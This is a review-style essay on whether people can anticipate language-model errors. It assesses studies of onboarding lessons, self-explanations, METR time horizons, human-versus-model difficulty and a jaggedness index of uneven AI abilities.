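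Stringham and colleagues then tested whether four automated methods could find and describe these groups without the labels. A language model rated how well the descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25. Descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. For example, the method described abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning". A much simpler method, which shows GPT-4o all the errors and asks what they have in common, reached 4.47 on the mathematics subjects but did worse elsewhere.

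Stringham and colleagues also questioned the test at the end, because someone may know that the model is likely to fail and still be unable to answer the question. GPT-3.5 got 43% of the machine-learning questions right, so learning to ignore it on those questions helps only people who can get more than 43% right on their own. The researchers therefore asked people only whether they would use the AI for each question.

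### Eighteen of twenty improved

Their 20 participants chose "use AI", "don't use AI" or "uncertain" for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then had lessons based on the descriptions from the 2023 study and made the same choices again for the same questions. Eighteen of them improved. The effect size was 0.88, which is conventionally large, and the result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). Because these lessons used the old descriptions, the descriptions' poor quality cannot fully explain why the earlier lessons had seemed useless.

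The results by subject were much less even.

| Subject | Accuracy before lessons | Accuracy after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Questions that fit no lesson | 0.00 | 0.63 |

No description mentioned moral scenarios, but participants had learned that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology, and they seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. They predicted failure on moral scenario questions 16 times before the lessons and only 3 times afterwards. Learners have to decide which new questions a description in words applies to. A plain list of subjects might have worked better here, and the 2023 card did list moral scenarios, with an accuracy of 44%.

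The last row of the table raises a bigger problem, because the correct response to questions that fitted no lesson was "uncertain". Nobody could have known this before the lessons. Each set contained five such questions. If these were among the 20, they alone raised the average score by about 16 points. The whole improvement was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level computer science background and 20 points for the others, so most of it may have come from learning when to choose "uncertain". According to the paper's appendix, the test scored whether people chose the right option "based on the onboarding". The test therefore seems to measure, at least in part, how well people remembered and applied the lessons rather than how well they predicted what GPT-3.5 would do.

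The study also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without lessons, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same questions again. The sample was small and unusual. Stringham and colleagues first tried paid online workers, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of six seemed to have understood the task. They then recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends. A more convincing study would use new questions after the lessons, include a group that gets no lessons, and score everyone against the model's actual answers.

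The new measure changed the conclusion, and the argument for separating foresight from problem-solving is sound. The experiment shows that people can learn rules about a model in about an hour, but it is weaker evidence that those rules help them foresee errors on questions they have not seen.

### Letting the model explain itself

Language models can also explain their own answers, which would take much less work than preparing lessons. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict what a model will say next. Their 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, if the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the second might be about a sports car. In a second phase,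 the volunteers could also read GPT-4's explanation.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, where random guessing would get 50%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study can't measure calibration exactly, because a five-point rating is not a probability, but people clearly felt they had learned far more than they had.

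Participants did best when the second question was close to the first, such as when "some" replaced "all" (82% without explanations and 84% with them). They did worst when the second question changed an assumption, such as by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king. On those questions they scored 36% without explanations and 40% with them, so they would have done better by reversing their predictions. Some explanations misled people with details that sounded relevant. One participant read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

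Hong and Roth found larger gains when other language models made the predictions, averaging about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. However, these models could decline to guess, which counted as an error. On one set of questions, explanations raised the share the weaker model made a guess on from 59% to 91%, but the accuracy of those guesses rose only from 82% to 88%. The human participants always had to guess, so their result is a cleaner test of whether explanations improve predictions.

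People in this experiment predicted the model's answers, not its errors. The two are closely related on a yes/no question, because someone who knows the correct answer and can predict the model's answer also knows whether the model will be wrong.

### Does experience help?

People who use a model every day might learn its weak spots without lessons. No study from 2026 seems to test this directly by giving new and experienced users the same questions. Hong and Roth's volunteers had plenty of experience and still predicted only 61% of answers, but the study had no beginners to compare them with. In the study by Stringham and colleagues, the lessons helped computer scientists less than others, perhaps because they already knew more about language models. The study had only 20 participants in total, so this difference is weak evidence.

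*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence, though it concerns a chatbot's behaviour rather than its mistakes. People read the chatbot's instructions and predicted how it would behave. They did poorly, and seeing its replies made their predictions worse. Their predictions improved when they could also see a visualization of activity inside the model. Seeing a chatbot's replies alone may therefore teach people little about how it behaves, at least in a short experiment.

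### Why lessons expire

A better model has fewer failure patterns to teach. On the same MathCAMPS problems where GPT-3.5 Turbo had five groups above the threshold, GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Someone who learned to recognize that group perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%. The group was also no easier to describe. The simple method that scored 4.47 on GPT-3.5's mathematics errors scored 3.00 on this group.

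The strongest current models are well below the threshold even on questions chosen to make models fail. Most errors on *Humanity's First Exam* involve vision, so teaching users to check answers about pictures would show them where to look for errors. But GPT-6.2 Astra failed only about 73 of its 3,264 attempts on that test. Even if every failure had been on a question with a picture, it would have answered about 25 such questions correctly for each one it got wrong, an error ratio of 0.04. Avoiding the model on questions with pictures would make sense only if an error did at least 25 times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

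Narrower lessons would be more useful if errors clustered in narrow groups, and to some extent they do. Kelly and colleagues found that a partly hidden object played a role in 16% of model failures, but they labelled only the failures, so the error ratio for hidden objects is unknown. A leading model that fails one question usually gets its close variants right, so even a narrow lesson would probably cover many correct answers.

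Models also change faster than researchers can write and test lessons. Stringham and colleagues published their study in December 2025, but its lessons were about GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model more than two years old. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models they reported on in November came out after that. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to select questions, was no longer available by then, and Google redirected requests for it to its successor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed 14.3% of attempts and the next version, Fable 5.2, failed 6.6%, so a user who had learned the older model's failures would have distrusted the newer one too much.

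Broad lessons probably last longer than narrow ones, since different companies' models often fail the same questions and visual errors remain common across them. But a lesson broad enough to still hold for several new models, such as being careful with answers about pictures, also applies to many correct answers.

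## Benchmark comparisons of human difficulty and model errors

Human projection would do little harm if models mostly failed on the things people find hard. But human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT 3.5's results on the school mathematics questions that Dreyfuss and Raux used. Two larger sets of tests, however, showed a strong link between human difficulty and model errors. Researchers in Valencia and Cambridge tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023, and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has tested models up to the autumn of 2026.

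### Five kinds of task, from easy to hard

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) covers ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers. The newest GPT models were the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

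| Task | Items | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | How many times one has to carry |
| Unscrambling words of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Naming the largest city within some distance of another | 2,341 | How little known the given city is |
| Answering science questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | Human judgements of difficulty |
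| Transforming text, such as sorting a patient's drugs alphabetically | 730 | Length of the text and amount of editing |

To compare the five tasks, Zhou and colleagues asked people how likely they thought a person was to fail, and converted each measure of difficulty to a scale from 0 to 100. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35, which means that people expect the average person to fail 35% of the time. The scale therefore measures expectations, which users rely on when they guess, and these can differ from actual failure rates.

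The researchers gave the models every item in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They sorted these into correct answers, wrong answers and "avoidant" ones, such as refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question.

### No safe range of difficulty

All the models did worse as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high except in BLOOM's results on addition. A user who expects more errors on harder questions is therefore right on average. Yet Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which a model could be trusted completely. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came closest to being fully reliable in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

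Models can still get easy questions wrong despite the high correlations, because a correlation only requires accuracy to fall as difficulty rises, not to be 100% on the easiest questions.

| Model | Easiest | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp limit | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gradual decline | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| Gradual decline, after improvement | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 80% |

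Difficulty predicts accuracy for all three models, but only the model with a sharp limit has questions that a user can leave unchecked. Improving the gradual model raises its average accuracy by 30 points, but it is still just as likely to get its easiest questions wrong. Difficulty also predicts its errors less well after the improvement, because the accuracy gap between the easiest and hardest questions shrinks from 80 points to 20.

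Zhou and colleagues measured how close each model came to having a sharp limit between the questions it could answer and those it couldn't. The models with further training scored worse than the raw ones, although they gave more correct answers. They scored worse partly because they had improved. A model that fails every hard question has an obvious limit, which becomes less clear once a better model solves some of those questions. "Less reliable" in the paper's title therefore means that users find the errors harder to predict. Most users would still get more correct answers from the models with further training.

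The evidence about easy questions is also stronger for some tasks than for others. Zhou and colleagues divided each task's items into 30 groups of equal size, so the easiest group is easy only relative to the others. Their three sample geography questions all have difficulties above 91. People expect to fail such questions, so a model's errors on them are hardly failures on easy questions. Anagrams are a better test because the short ones really are easy, and the GPT models still got some of them wrong.

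### Wrong answers in place of refusals

Further training also changed how models failed. Raw models often produced text that nobody would mistake for an answer. The later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Avoidance hardly increased with difficulty, so models were not selectively declining the questions they were most likely to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused the change by penalizing hedged answers.

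The later models were less sensitive to wording, though not at every level of difficulty. A model sensitive to wording might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed on "3913 + 92 =". Some wordings worked better than average on hard items and worse on easy ones, so a user who finds that a wording works on hard questions could be wrong to assume that it will work on easy ones.

In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues showed people the models' answers and asked them to mark each one as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers. They did not reject more answers as questions got harder, even though they could recognize hard questions and the models made more errors on them. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where people accepted few wrong answers. Both are easy to check. For an anagram, anyone can compare the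 letters of the proposed word with those in the puzzle. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably have caught more of the chemistry errors.

### Mummy and yummy

The *Nature* study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, so it now mainly describes an earlier generation of models. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples from four 2024 models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which both reason before answering. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" instead of "yummy" for "myyum". o1-mini spent 103 seconds on one very hard question and then gave a wrong answer.

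These examples show that the failures still occurred in 2024, but not how often, because the researchers picked pairs in which a model had solved a hard item and failed an easy one. A model that got 99.9% of easy anagrams right would still produce such pairs if it were tested on enough of them.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures human difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, which summarizes a model's ability as a "time horizon". A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model may need much less time.

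The version that METR used until the spring of 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's figure instead. Each model then attempts every task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

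$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds of success drop each time the task length doubles. The chance is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

If $\beta$ is 0.69, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. A model with a two-hour horizon then succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. On one-minute tasks its odds are 120 to 1, so it still fails about one in 121. The fitted curve never reaches 100%, and METR's data are not enough to determine whether real models have a range of task lengths in which they never fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring even a 99% horizon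 would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

The time horizons METR estimates have grown quickly, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in 2025. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure that one of its researchers discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The estimate for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

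In November 2026, after adding longer and more open-ended tasks, METR published new estimates in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

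The human completion times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative analysis, but the horizons were less robust. If the recorded times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

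### Tasks of the same length

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, and compared this with the human times. They found that human time strongly predicted difficulty for AI across the whole range, from seconds to about 30 hours. As a rough standard, they consider human time a useful predictor if it accounts for half of the variation in difficulty.

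Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for AI. The curve that METR fits does not allow for this flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for it, they predicted success on held-out tasks better than the standard curve did, on all 12 of the scores they calculated. A rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

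Even where human time is informative, it leaves most of the differences between tasks of similar length unexplained. In an example from METR, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the human times would give GPT-5 about a 50% chance on each task and get a Brier score of 0.25. One who knew the model's success rate on each task would score 0.08 or less. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from not knowing these success rates, rather than from chance differences between runs.

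The other models show the same pattern. If success depended only on how long a task takes a person, the model's ability and luck, a model would succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of the sets of repeated runs. The actual figure was 83%, so something other than length also affects whether a particular model can do a task. An assessor, a separate model that predicts success item by item, may be able to detect these other factors, but a user who knows only the human completion time cannot.

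Human time is also a worse guide outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

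Work inside companies may differ from METR's tasks even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Errors in the extrapolation could explain part of the gap. But METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

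### Why school mathematics looked different

Human difficulty is a strong predictor in these tests but nearly useless for predicting ChatGPT's answers in school mathematics. Differences between generations of models cannot be the main reason for this discrepancy, because Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 as it was in March 2023, and Dreyfuss and Raux used a version from August of the same year.

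One reason is that Zhou and colleagues calculated their correlations from the average accuracy of each group of items, while the 0.2% refers to single answers. Suppose that a model's accuracy falls steadily from 95% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest. The group averages would correlate almost perfectly with difficulty. Yet difficulty would explain less than 5% of the variation in single answers, because the model gets most questions right and some wrong at every level. Ranking the questions by difficulty would give an AUC of 0.66, which is better than guessing, but many errors would still fall on the easier questions.

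This cannot be the whole explanation, since ChatGPT's average accuracy on the mathematics questions also varied little with difficulty. The range of difficulty probably matters more. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of thousands, while questions in a school test all take minutes at most. Even among METR's tasks, those that take between 2 and 30 minutes show hardly any relationship between length and model success. ChatGPT 3.5 would surely have done worse on research problems than on "7 + 5" if a test had included both.

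How closely human difficulty tracks model errors also depends on the mix of tasks. A sum with more digits, as in Zhou and colleagues' additions, has more steps at which either a person or a model can slip, and so does a programming job that takes days instead of minutes. School mathematics covers many topics, and a question can be hard for a fourteen-year-old, or for an adult who left school long ago, because it requires a formula they have forgotten. A language model is unlikely to forget the formula, but it may misread a diagram that a child would understand.

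As models improve, the range in which human difficulty is informative moves up to longer tasks. Under the invented slope from above, where the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, a model with a 40-hour horizon would fail about one in 2,400 tasks that take a person one minute. GPT-6.2 Astra fails about one attempt in 45 on the elementary questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. That test singles out models' weak spots, mainly in vision, so the result does not refute METR's curve for software, but it does show how far off a user would be in applying the curve to pictures of coffee mugs. Human difficulty is a reasonable guide for deciding whether to give a model an hour's programming or a month's, but it is little help in choosing which of twenty short answers to check.

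### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

A model might do poorly on the questions people find hard because it makes the same mistakes they do. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this with questions about everyday situations, which they gave to 142 people and 46 language models (42 open-weight and four proprietary). Each question describes a scene and offers two ways to complete it. One question says that the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asks whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, but people and models often choose warmer.

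People answered 71% of the questions correctly. They did better when a person stood north or south of a distant city than when the person stood north or south of a nearby painting, although the logic is the same. Many models showed the same difference. Google's small Gemma 4 12B resembled people most. Its correlation with human accuracy was 0.89 across 22 averages, one for each combination of 11 categories and two question formats. The resemblance was only moderate on individual questions within a category. The tests of difficulty showed the same gap between averages and single items.

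Gemma 4 12B was also not very good at the task, with 61% correct. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both resembled people less. So human mistakes may predict a mediocre model's errors better than a strong one's, although a model that makes few errors gives researchers less to compare. Each question also had only two possible answers, so a person and a model that both got it wrong necessarily gave the same answer, even if they reached it in different ways.

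Strong models may share more of their errors. A spatial puzzle in *Humanity's First Exam* that 15 of 18 models failed suggests this. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different companies gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because their training data overlap. The errors were concentrated in questions about probability and knowledge that is still changing. The study did not compare the models' errors with those of human geneticists.

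Open-ended puzzles show more about how an error arose, because many wrong answers are possible. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used a set of such puzzles called ARC in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They collected 6,261 different wrong answers from people and 4,166 from openly available reasoning models.

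For each wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues started with a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. They had a language model suggest changes to a few lines, ran the altered programs, and kept only those that produced exactly that wrong answer. They found such programs for about half of the errors, both human and machine. The programs are possible explanations of the errors, not records of what the person or model was thinking.

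People and models made similar errors. Both used rules that were too simple, rules that fitted only some of the examples, and rules that linked unrelated features of the puzzle. In one puzzle, the solver has to pick the least common object, but one person's answer matched a rule that picks the rightmost object. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third. The amount of reasoning a model did predicted how much it simplified and how much of the evidence its rule explained.

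Someone who knows this can guess what a wrong answer will look like, even without knowing which puzzles a model will fail. They can also check for errors by asking the model for its rule and testing that rule on every example. Only 1.7% of the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce came from a rule that fitted all the examples, so this check would have exposed nearly all of them.

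## Measuring the uneven profile of AI abilities

How hard people find a task is a poor guide to a model's errors when the model and people are good at different things. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation back to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that AI systems could outperform people at some tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. He also noted that high-level reasoning took little computation compared with low-level perception. This pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, reappeared in language models. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could do complex language tasks after seeing a few examples, but it was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

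The word "jagged" comes from "jagged technological frontier", a term coined in a 2023 experiment with management consultants. The frontier separates the tasks AI can do from those it can't, and two tasks that look equally hard may lie on opposite sides of it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, recalls in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing) that the team wanted a name for abilities that didn't match human intuitions about difficulty.

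### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. They start by choosing $N$ tasks and finding the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of people's scores on each one. The model's score $x_i$ then becomes a number of human standard deviations above or below the human mean, with a cap $C$ (such as 3) on extreme values:

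$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

The jaggedness index is the spread of these numbers around their own mean $\bar z$:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}.$$

The index runs from 0 to $C$. A model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything has an index of 0, so a model can have a smooth profile and still perform poorly.

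Their worked example has two tasks: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with a maximum score of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, so $z$ = 1.99 | 41%, so $z$ = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, so $z$ = 2.29 | 75%, so $z$ = 0.47 | 0.91 |

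With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two $z$ values. Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor at both tasks but improved more at the visual puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

### What two tasks cannot establish

Morris and colleagues present the example to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two benchmarks. Other reasonable choices give very different results, so the example supports no broader conclusion.

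| Choices | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| As published, with a cap of 3 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Cap of 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary adults as the baseline for mathematics, cap of 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary adults as the baseline for mathematics, no cap | 6.86 | 6.64 |
| Clock reading as a third task, cap of 3 | 2.05 | 2.19 |

The last row reverses the conclusion. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a test of reading analogue clocks, lists scores of 18.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 90.7% for people. Unless people's scores vary by more than about 20 points, both models are at the cap of −3. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three tasks, but the cap hides its progress on clocks, so its higher scores on the other two make it look more jagged.

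The baseline matters because the two human groups in the published example differ. Students qualify for AIME through earlier competitions, and Morris and colleagues treat their average as an expert one. The rows for ordinary adults assume an invented mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts both models more than 12 standard deviations above that mean. With scores that high, the cap largely determines the index. Morris and colleagues suggest capping at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance (2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above the mean). Either cap leaves their own example unchanged, but with ordinary adults as the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be 1.66 with the lower cap and 2.06 with the higher one.

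The tests also have different ceilings. A perfect score is worth 2.50 standard deviations on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both would still have an index of 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics and had much more room to improve on the puzzles, so part of the smoothing was almost inevitable once a better model came along.

A full profile would need many more tasks, which researchers could choose in several ways. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities have a manageable ten to twenty broad categories, but nobody has established that a model's score on "memory" predicts its usefulness at work. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but one European catalogue lists about 14,000 of them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes ten cognitive faculties and stresses that a profile should include the uncertainty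 of each score, since the same model can perform very differently when it repeats a task.

### The profile in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This score is the share of real freelance projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025).

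These figures come from two different models, but the contrast is even sharper within a single model, GPT-6 Astra, which scores about 21% on the freelance projects in Anthropic's table. However, the two scales are not comparable. A second professional of equal skill would beat or match the first only somewhat more than half the time, so 41.3% is closer to human performance than it looks.

Other recent results have the same problem.

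| Task | Model | Score | What a full score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Every answer is correct |
| Reading analogue clocks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | Every reading is correct (people score 90.7%) |
| Epoch AI's own office work | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 65% | The work meets every point of the marking scheme |
| Interpreting scientific images | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% | Every answer is correct on all three tries |
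| Drawing floor plans from photographs | Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | Every plan is perfect (people score 58.6%) |
| Freelance projects | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Every project is at least as good as the professional's |

The score for floor plans, from Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, is lower than the score for clocks, but it equals the human score on the same task, while the clock score is 24 points below the human one. Measuring models against people, as Morris and colleagues propose, at least avoids mistaking a lower score for a weaker ability. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides the results for scientific images, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides those for office work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models and found that none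 met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

On short, elementary questions, people and models have nearly opposite profiles. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%, compared with 98% for models) and most accurate on visual ones (84%, compared with 83% for models). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. The people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, so the order of the categories is more reliable than the percentages.

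The remaining weaknesses in office work are harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and thinks its gaps are no longer simple errors or invented facts. If he is right, users will also find these gaps harder to anticipate, because a weakness like "it can't count" is much easier to remember than one with no name.

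### Whether models can tell the time yet

The best-known weak spot in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, is reading analogue clocks. The best model in ClockBench's first round, in September 2025, read 13.3% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% by March 2026, and *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reported in September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.7%. The weakness has shrunk a great deal in a year but not disappeared, and newer models may have reduced it further.

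When models in Stanford HAI's comparison misread a clock, they were typically off by one to three hours, while people were typically off by three minutes. A user with even a rough idea of the time would notice most of the models' mistakes.

The AI Index also reported that agents failed about a third of the time on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use. On a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra therefore fails more than a quarter of the tasks, but the two versions are different tests, so comparing their scores can't show a trend.

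### Why the profile is uneven

Training data is the most obvious explanation, and drawings of clocks are some good evidence for it. Watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image-generating models to draw three clocks. When he did not specify a time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. When he asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 most current models got all three right in only 34% of pictures. Describing the position of the hands in words didn't help, but adding a drawing of a dial to the request raised the figure to 75%. So the models can usually draw other times, but they default to the time most common in their training data.

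More examples do not always solve the problem. The AI Index describes a 2025 study in which Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging their direction. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty comes less from the data than from combining several visual cues. This conclusion may be too strong, because the 5,000 pictures were a small and uniform sample, and a larger, more varied one might have worked.

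*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) offers a broader version of the data explanation. Some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so a model trained only on recorded behaviour learns little about them. This would explain why models write better than they plan, but it remains a proposal. Testing it would require training models on data about how people think and checking whether the gaps close.

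A second explanation is that AI systems improve most on tasks a computer can check. Developers use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which is easy when a program can verify a proof or run some code, and harder when a person has to judge a logo. This explanation predicts the gap between mathematics and freelance work. It also fits METR's finding that models did well on automatically scored tasks but designed no useful AI evaluations. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically by treating training as a fixed budget. In this model, concentrating the budget on some abilities guarantees at least a certain amount of unevenness in how much abilities improve, and the others lose out unless they share enough structure with the favoured ones.

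A checkable answer isn't enough to make models good at a task, however. A program can generate endless clock faces with known answers, yet models read clocks badly until someone published a benchmark. Illingworth attributes the rapid improvement afterwards to this supply of labelled examples. Developers' priorities may therefore matter as much as checkability. Mollick makes a similar point about mathematics, at which models improved quickly once it became an obvious obstacle. The evidence is circumstantial because developers rarely publish what they trained on, and because checkable tasks also differ from other tasks in length and in how much context they need.

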